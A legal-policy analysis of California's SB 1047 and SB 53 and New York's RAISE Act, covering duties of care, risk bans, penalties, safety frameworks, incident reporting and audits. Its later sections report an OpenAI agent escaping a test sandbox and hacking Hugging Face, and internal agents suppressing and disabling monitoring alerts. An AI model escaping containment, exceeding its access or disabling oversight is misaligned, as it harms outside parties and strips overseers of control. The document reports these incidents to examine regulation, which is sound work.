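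Supporters of the bill tended to treat the ban as a minor addition. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is circular, but it applies the test to the risk rather than the precautions. thezvi wrote that a developer with a nominally adequate protocol could violate the statute only by failing to take reasonable care or to follow its own procedures. On that reading, (c) adds nothing. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described an earlier version of the ban as applying only in extreme cases. The same committee's analysis of Wiener's next bill, *SB 53* (2025), listed SB 1047's ban separately from its duty to implement reasonable safeguards.

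The two standards are better read as separate. In practice, they would have led to different results mainly when a developer knew its model was dangerous, had run out of ways to make it safer, and still wanted to release it.

### Judging care against rivals' protocols

The bill gave courts four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
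- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models, both as written and as carried out;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". They applied only to reasonable care, so a developer accused of breaking the release ban could not have relied on them directly.

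Anthropic counted the link between liability and the quality of a company's protocol among the bill's main benefits. Under a rule that merely required every company to have a protocol, a company could write a weak one. Under SB 1047, a weak protocol would have counted against the company after an accident. The second consideration gave companies some incentive to promise less, because a company that promised a great deal and delivered most of it could look worse on that point than one that promised little and delivered all of it. The first and third considerations limited the advantage of promising little.

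Comparison with rivals could have helped or hurt a developer. In its July letter to Wiener, Anthropic named several companies' existing safety frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind and the startup Magic, and noted that 16 companies had committed to publishing one at a summit in Seoul that May. Those frameworks would have been the first available for comparison. SB 1047 would have added more by requiring every covered developer to publish its protocol, so a plaintiff's expert could have compared them and easily shown that a company lacked a serious framework. If one company then introduced a better test for biological risks, its rivals would have had a reason to adopt it before a jury asked why they had not.

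A company already at the industry norm would have had less reason to improve, because its lawyers could say that its protocol was comparable to everyone else's even if everyone's was poor. The bill would not have made this a complete defense, and neither does the common law. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat owner was held liable despite following industry custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies that decision to AI. According to the paper, accepted standards for frontier developers include a plan to halt work on systems that prove unacceptably risky, yet many leading companies do not appear to follow the relevant federal guidance. That failure could breach their duty of care even though it is common.

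The comparison would therefore have raised standards more reliably at the weakest companies than at average ones. It would have been least useful for the most advanced model, because the first company to reach a new level of capability has no developers of "comparably powerful models" to be measured against. A court would then have had to rely on the quality of the protocol and the rigor of the company's investigation.

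### Penalties, damages and injunctions

The final bill kept the June version's maximum civil penalties, which were 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill did not say whether several failings that led to one accident would count as one violation or several.

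The attorney general could seek the penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This threshold was much lower than critical harm. For example, the attorney general could seek the penalty if a developer's careless safeguards let a criminal use the model to injure one person.

After a disaster, damages would have mattered much more than penalties. To qualify as a critical harm by cost alone, a cyberattack had to cause at least $500 million of damage, which is fifty times the maximum first penalty for a $100 million model. The attorney general could seek monetary damages, and punitive damages under California's ordinary rules, with no cap tied to the cost of training. The bill also preserved injured people's existing right to sue under tort law. A developer could not use contracts to shift its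 liability under the bill to customers. Courts had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the group had structured itself to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would frustrate recovery. This rule partly addressed the problem that a company can lose no more than it owns, but it could not help if the whole group was worth less than the damage.

The attorney general could have sought an injunction before any harm if, in thezvi's example, a developer simply refused to publish a protocol. Anthropic still considered the power to enforce the entire bill this way "a vector for overreach", although it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. By contrast, *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, an advocacy group's article in Tech Policy Press, argued that the August amendments had effectively erased the bill's enforcement mechanisms. That overstates the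 change, because the bill kept damages and injunctions. But the attorney general would have had no financial penalty to use against a careless developer when correcting the carelessness would do the most good.

### Vagueness

Opponents argued that nobody could tell in advance what reasonable care would require. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed with a model if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility that a third party would use it to cause a critical harm. The newsletter essay *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill's compliance standards "murky".

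Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, quoted a blog commenter who had put the objection into numbers with the Hand formula. If AI could destroy everything of value, the commenter reasoned, the loss L is infinite and the law demands unlimited precautions. Even if L is capped at $100 trillion, a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify spending up to

0.10 × $100 trillion = $10 trillion.

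This calculation credits a single precaution with eliminating the whole risk, when the formula counts only the loss that the precaution would avert. A safeguard that lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points would be worth

0.00001 × $100 trillion = $1 billion.

That is far below $10 trillion but still ten times the computing cost of the smallest covered model, for a change in probability that no test could detect. The commenter added that such a case would never reach a court because nobody would be left to sue. Under SB 1047, however, the attorney general could have sought an injunction beforehand. The formula is of little help when the possible loss is this large, so a judge would have had to rely on evidence about sensible testing and safeguards.

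Supporters replied that the standard echoed existing law (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). The answer to the Chamber's question is therefore yes, since negligence law has never required anyone to eliminate a risk. *My takes on SB 1047* compares the duty with driving: reasonable care does not require people to drive at two miles an hour, even though that would prevent most deaths on the road. The essay's author supported the bill but considered the standard too weak to stop AI from killing everyone. Others wanted strict liability as well, which a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI had argued for in May.

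The reply is correct about the law but does not help a developer much in practice, because courts have decided thousands of cases about careless driving but none about the careless release of a frontier model. Two members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the speaker of the Assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations on which the bill depended were "significantly underdeveloped". SB 1047 provided for official guidance by January 2027, which developers would have had to consider but not necessarily follow. *SB 1047 is Amended* also objected to this guidance, predicting that it would become de facto rules. A critic who wants clearer rules usually has to accept more official influence over them.

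### Hindsight

Jurors in a negligence case already know that something went terribly wrong, so they may easily believe that the developer should have foreseen it. *My takes on SB 1047* considers a company that thoroughly tests an openly released model and finds that it cannot help make a biological weapon. A few years later, someone invents a much better way to connect models to software tools and uses the old model to make such a weapon. The essay concludes that the company would not be liable, because it could not reasonably have anticipated the breakthrough.

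That conclusion holds only for real surprises. SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for later modifications, and the usefulness of connecting models to tools was well known in 2024. A developer that tested its model only in its original form could not have called ordinary improvements unforeseeable. The test records would have offered some protection against hindsight by showing a jury what the developer knew at the time, but they would also have shown any warning signs the developer had ignored.

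### Open-weight models

Developers of open models, also called open-weight models, publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would end open releases of large models, because someone else could fine-tune one on weapons data that the developer had never used. It compared the developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around the engine. Lofgren and Eshoo expected developers to keep their best models closed. They added that people elsewhere could still publish modified models that Californians could download, and that federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would do more good.

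SB 1047 would not have made a developer automatically liable for what other people did with its model, so the Chamber exaggerated in its comparison. Calvin points out that the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm if a malicious user could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

This limit protected models that added little to what a malicious user could already do, and in 2024 supporters believed this was true of open models generally. It would not have protected a much more capable model. *My takes on SB 1047* accepts this, and argues that a developer should not publish a model that could cause a critical harm if someone can strip its safeguards with known methods for less than $10 million, unless the benefits outweigh the danger. On that view, the bill would sometimes have prevented a company from releasing a model openly while allowing it to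 offer the same model behind its own controls. The opponents were right that this would have burdened open models in particular. Whether that was a defect depends on how likely open models were to become that dangerous and how much the public would have lost without them.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

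The criticism about small models was accurate, because the agency could not have extended the bill to a model that was cheap to train, however dangerous it was. thezvi had defended the thresholds as the best available sign that a model might be dangerous, and noted that they only determined which developers had to test for dangerous capabilities. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the duty of care concerned critical harms and would have required little where such harms were unlikely. However, the requirements for audits, published protocols and signed statements would have applied to every covered model, whatever its use.

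Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that it should adopt safety protocols and enforce severe consequences for bad actors. He said a California-only approach might well be warranted, provided it rested on "empirical evidence and science". He did not criticize the reasonable care standard or the ban on unreasonable risk, and he did not mention open-weight models.

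In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity and said he looked forward to working with the governor's AI safety working group. That group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. By July, Wiener had a narrower bill before the Assembly that was meant to put the group's recommendations into law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

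## California's SB 53: publishing a safety framework and following it

SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it lets the state fine a company that doesn't follow its own plan. It does not impose a duty of reasonable care or ban the release of a dangerous model. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

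### From the veto to "trust but verify"

The bill began as a modest measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that Wiener introduced it in January 2025 and that the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. Its safety provisions came after the governor's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

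The experts endorsed no particular bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted their argument at length in July 2025. They argued that AI developers hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they might fail, and compared them with tobacco companies, which concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. If developers have to disclose their safety practices and outsiders verify them, the experts reasoned, anyone can see which companies are neglecting safety, and companies have a reason to compete on it. The experts also wanted independent evaluators, warning that disclosure is not enough because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology.

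This approach suited Newsom, whose veto message had asked for rules based on evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, describes SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose how it works, government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use the results to write later rules.

Senator Scott Wiener took up the idea within weeks. His press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the expanded bill as the country's first transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. He later told the Assembly that SB 53 would show that safety "does not stifle success".

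In early September, legislators narrowed the bill by removing independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "very light-touch" and said the changes addressed opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the narrowing to tech industry lobbying.

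Anthropic supported the bill, contrasting its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations wanted further changes. They complained, among other things, that SB 53 placed most of its duties on companies with high revenue, although the governor's own experts had warned that small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build risky models. The experts did advise against thresholds based on company size in their report. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 29–8.

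### What the framework must cover

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten matters that the framework must address. The most important cover how the developer sets thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, tests the model against them, and applies safeguards based on the results. They also cover how the developer reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house.

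The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The other required topics are the adoption of national, international and industry standards, updates to the framework, and internal governance.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of three kinds:

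- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The July version of the bill covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". In the final version, the listed kind of cyberattack excludes attacks by criminals who closely direct a model, regardless of the damage.

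Two other wording changes affected how much a framework binds its developer. The July version required a protocol that described the developer's practices "in specific detail", while the enacted law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each matter, which allows vaguer commitments. The July version also required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. Legislators later added the words "comply with", which made it clearer that a developer must keep its commitments.

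Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can change them at any time without advance notice or anyone's consent, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law does not settle which version binds a company that weakens its framework, releases a model under the new terms and publishes those terms three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old version remains binding until the company publishes the new one, since otherwise the duty to publish would mean little.

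### Reports, incidents and false statements

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic report covers facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and contains little about safety. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in the model card or system card that most of them already publish.

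The July version would also have required a developer to explain why and how it decided to release the model, and to describe the limitations of its assessments. A court or regulator judging whether a risk was reasonable would want this information. The enacted law does not require it, so a company can report its test results without explaining why it found the remaining risk acceptable.

The public transparency report applies only to models that a company makes available to others. For models used internally, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, though the July version of the bill would have required developers to publish such assessments on their websites.

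Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident qualifies if it falls into one of four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
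- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but unreasonable statement is not protected. The exception tests whether a developer's statements about risk were reasonable, but the law nowhere tests whether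 the risk itself is reasonable.

A ban on false statements can discourage companies from making true ones. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum summary, argued that companies would find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. Others replied that bad faith is hard to prove and that the law requires companies to discuss catastrophic risk in their frameworks and transparency reports. The first commenter answered that executives could still stay silent in interviews and blog posts. That seems correct, but the information lost is probably small compared with what the mandatory documents add, as long as those documents are detailed.

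Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations of SB 53, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, to the attorney general or federal authorities, and developers may not retaliate. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. SB 53 puts a burden of proof on developers only in retaliation disputes. In a case about whether a developer followed its framework, the attorney general has the usual burden of proving the violation.

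### Standards that the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, prescribe safeguards, or prohibit any release. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down the models under their control. In July, legislators added a requirement to SB 53 that developers disclose whether they could do this, but the enacted list of required disclosures omits it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

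The legislature did mention care in its findings, the statements of fact and purpose at the start of the act. In finding 1(p), it declared its intent to create more transparency and added that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" (another name for reasonable care) "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The Hand formula likewise ties the care required to the scale of the risk.

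The finding creates no duty, however. Findings explain why a legislature acted, while the sections that follow set out what a developer "shall" do. The penalty section allows fines for missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not for careless development. Even in the finding, the legislature declares an intent to create transparency but only hopes for due care.

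A lawyer for the state could still cite the finding where a binding provision is unclear, particularly because section 5 directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. For example, citing it might help persuade a judge that a two-page statement of good intentions is not a framework, since the law defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But the finding could not justify fining a developer that followed a proper framework and still released its model carelessly. Section 5 also preserves duties under other laws, so developers still owe reasonable care under negligence law.

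### What a breach costs

A violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been at least ten times as high and would have risen with the cost of the model.

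The July version of SB 53 based penalties on whether a violation was knowing and how dangerous it was. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a developer could have avoided the fine for a first violation by correcting it within 30 days. A company that knowingly created a material risk of death or catastrophe would have faced up to $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The enacted version dropped the larger penalty for repeated violations and the grace period. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. That is possible in theory, but a court must set the amount according to severity, so the fine for a late document that harmed nobody should be much lower.

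The enacted penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements. The penalty section does not provide for injunctions, which SB 1047 had expressly allowed, but the attorney general may be able to seek one under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

Unlike the final version of SB 1047, SB 53 lets the state fine a company before any harm or imminent danger. The attorney general only has to show that a developer broke its framework. The fine is smaller, but the state can seek it while the company can still correct the problem.

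### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

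OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws.

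If such a case reached court, the judge would have to interpret the company's promise much like a contract. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state, but they also hesitate to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favor the developer. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies. Good faith would protect OpenAI from a charge of making false statements but not from one of failing to comply with its framework, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

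A company may also be unable to rely on an explanation in a safety report. An explanation that only restates what the framework already meant changes nothing. If the explanation removes a safeguard the company promised in the framework, it is arguably a material modification, and the company would have to publish a revised framework and justify the change.

The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published both its promise and its safety report, which is how the expert group had expected transparency to work. But those documents did not show which safeguards OpenAI had used, and the company could defend itself by pointing out that its own text was vague.

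### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI announced a more serious incident on July 21, 2026, saying that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

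That could happen because the bill defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only for disasters far larger than a break-in at one company. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July version of the bill was broader and would have required developers to report any loss of control that caused "damage to, or loss of, property", including intangible property. A hack of another company's servers could well have qualified. Developers would also have had to report the first time a model reached one of their own danger thresholds, which would have warned the state before any incident.

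Wiener, who had promoted SB 53 as a landmark a year earlier, now said that Newsom should have accepted the original draft. On reporting, the incident supports his criticism. A law designed to gather evidence about AI risks should presumably do so when an AI system escapes its developer's control and attacks another company, but the public learned of this hack because OpenAI announced it.

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community, and that its safety promises are deceptive. The announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), accuses OpenAI of developing and testing models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public adequately. This accusation concerns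 the quality of the safeguards, which SB 53 leaves to the company. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, a much heavier sanction than a $1 million fine. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July.

The suit also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This behavior comes closer to a critical safety incident, because the law covers models that deceive their developer to subvert monitoring. It would still have to involve deception and materially increase catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. Any report the developer files is exempt from California's public records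 law. The Office of Emergency Services is to begin publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027.

### Whether developers can make weak promises

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low floor. He said a company must adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice," which it can change as needed, and must not violate the plan or lie about it. That is a fair summary of the law, and it means a developer with a weak plan can still comply with the law.

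If two developers release equally dangerous models, SB 53 may let the state fine only the one that made the more demanding promise. Suppose one developer's framework promises to withhold any model that helps novices complete more than a stated share of the steps in making a pathogen, while the other's promises only that a committee of executives will consider the test results. Both models exceed the stated share, and both companies release them. The first company has broken its framework and can be fined. The second has complied, provided that its committee met and considered the results.

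Companies defined their risk thresholds differently before SB 53. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces two examples from 2025 that the expert group had cited. A model reached Google's critical level for cyberattacks if it could give an attacker a cost reduction "of an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least tenfold. A model reached OpenAI's high-risk threshold for biology if it could "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". An outsider could try to measure a tenfold reduction in cost, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as meaningful help.

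Both thresholds mark when a model is dangerous enough to need more attention, but they don't limit how much risk may remain after the company adds safeguards. A developer subject to SB 53 must describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but it can describe a process of judgment without committing to a maximum probability of disaster or to any comparison of costs and benefits.

The law does put some pressure on companies to promise more. Frameworks are public, so customers, employees and journalists can compare them. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and justify it. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. A plaintiff could also use a thin framework against a company in a negligence suit.

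These pressures are better at preventing a developer from quietly weakening its framework than at improving one that was weak from the beginning. SB 53's closest equivalent to SB 1047's comparison with rivals' protocols is the requirement that developers describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the industry agrees on demanding practices, a developer that ignores them will at least have to reveal that publicly, but the requirement adds nothing if the industry agrees on very little.

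### Whether anyone checks

In July 2025, the Assembly committee wrote that the public should not expect AI companies to assess themselves without independent oversight, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. The committee therefore added a requirement for annual audits by independent firms, but delayed it until 2030 because few qualified auditors existed.

The auditors would have determined whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and identified any passages too unclear for them to tell. They could have caught the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework before a model release led to a public dispute over it. They would not have judged whether the protocol was good enough. Legislators removed the whole audit requirement in September.

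The enacted law relies on less regular sources of verification. Developers must report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but a company can report that none did. Employees can disclose violations, but the September amendments removed protection for contractors, including outside specialists hired to attack models in tests. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not expressly give any official the power to demand that text. The attorney general would need to use general investigative powers or obtain it in a lawsuit.

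Ziosi describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which is generous, since the law mostly gives those bodies documents to read. Ziosi also accepts that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Whistleblowers, watchdogs and the attorney general can all check compliance, so the objection that nobody verifies it is too strong. But SB 53 does not require anyone to check routinely whether a developer followed its framework.

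The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York has adopted much of California's model. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further by also requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, two years before California's abandoned audit requirement would have begun. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called SB 315 the first state law of its kind.

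Regular audits are a good answer to the complaint that nobody checks, since an auditor with access to internal records can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about empty promises, because an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework has to pass a company that kept minimal promises. If auditors could also decide whether the safeguards are adequate, they would need a standard for adequacy, and Anthropic's objection to having auditors judge reasonable care under SB 1047 would apply again.

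## New York's RAISE Act: the ban on unreasonable risk and its removal

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The bill required large developers to write and publish a safety plan, and it banned them from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to replace nearly all of its text. The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows SB 53 and, like that law, contains no such ban.

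### The bill as passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. Before deploying a model, a covered company had to implement a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and give state officials a nearly complete copy on request. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Section 1421(2) prohibited any deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

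Under the bill, deploying a model meant using it or offering it to others, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating it. The ban would therefore have applied to a developer that kept a dangerous model in-house and used it for other projects. The developer could still have tested the model, so the ban probably would not have covered the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face during a test.

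SB 1047 also combined a duty to install safeguards with a ban on dangerous releases, but its test for the safeguards was reasonable care. New York's bill used unreasonable risk as the test for both. If a developer installed every safeguard it could think of and an unreasonable risk remained, the attorney general could have argued that it had broken the safeguard duty as well as the ban, because the safeguards were supposed to prevent that risk. The developer would have replied that "appropriate" safeguards are the ones a careful company would choose. The bill did not define "appropriate", so a court would have had to decide.

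Legislators did not change the wording of the ban between March and June 2025, but they weakened much of the rest of the bill. The first version, which the New York State Senate published in March, also required annual outside audits and protocols specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following them, and it protected employees who reported dangers. The bill that passed included none of these provisions.

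### Critical harm and the acts of other people

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in financial or property damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's model. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. As under SB 53, a cyberattack that a person closely directed probably would not have counted.

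Many of the feared disasters involve a terrorist or criminal misusing a model. Under the bill, harm that another person inflicted counted only if it met three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

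If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen that killed 200 people, whether the first condition was met would depend on how much the model helped. It would probably be met if the model solved laboratory problems that the terrorist could not solve, but not if it only repeated information from a textbook.

The second condition would have been harder for the state to prove, since no particular release makes a terrorist attack probable in the everyday sense. But lawyers have long used "natural and probable consequence" for results that are foreseeable without being likely, and a court would probably have read the bill that way. If "probable" had meant "likely," the ban would hardly ever have applied to bioterrorism, one of the sponsors' main concerns.

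The third condition could have weakened the ban in the case where it mattered most, when a developer knew its model was dangerous and had run out of ways to make it safer. The developer could have argued that no other design or protocol would have prevented the attack, so the deaths were not "critical harm". The attorney general would have answered that a safety protocol can include withholding a model or offering it only to vetted users. That reading is more sensible, because the alternative would give developers more freedom when fewer safeguards exist, but the text did not settle the point. The three conditions did not apply to harm a model did on its own, so the ban would have been stricter for such harm than for harm from misuse.

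The March print had been simpler. It counted harm by another person if the developer's activities made that harm "substantially easier or more likely".

### Penalties without harm

The attorney general could have asked a court for a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, depending on severity. The court could also have issued an injunction. Unlike the final SB 1047, the New York bill allowed penalties even when nobody had been harmed and no disaster was imminent. It did not let injured people sue under the act itself.

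The first print had capped penalties at 5% and then 15% of everything a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models. The fixed amounts match those percentages for a developer that had spent $200 million:

0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

0.15 × $200 million = $30 million.

For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the change cut the maximum first penalty from $100 million to $10 million.

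The attorney general would have had the usual burden of proving that a deployment created an unreasonable risk. But the bill defined neither "unreasonable" nor "appropriate", and it had no equivalent of SB 1047's four considerations for judging a developer's care. No agency was responsible for issuing guidance. A court would have had to look elsewhere for a definition, and "unreasonable risk" has a long history in federal law.

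### "Unreasonable risk" in other American statutes

In the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, Congress gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission the power to set safety standards. A standard must be reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce "an unreasonable risk of injury", which the act does not define. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978), a federal appeals court applied the phrase to a standard for swimming pool slides. The court weighed the severity and likelihood of the injuries against the harm that the regulation would do to manufacturers and consumers, a balance familiar from tort law. It struck down the parts of the standard that required warning signs and a ladder chain. In 1981 Congress added an express requirement that a standard's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.

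The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 used the same phrase for chemicals, and at first that standard also involved weighing costs against benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the same appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. The judges doubted that Congress would have thought it reasonable to spend $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years.

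Congress amended the act in 2016 to require EPA to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must restrict it enough to remove that risk. The agency considers cost only afterwards, when it chooses among restrictions or exempts critical uses. In 2024 EPA used the amended act to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States.

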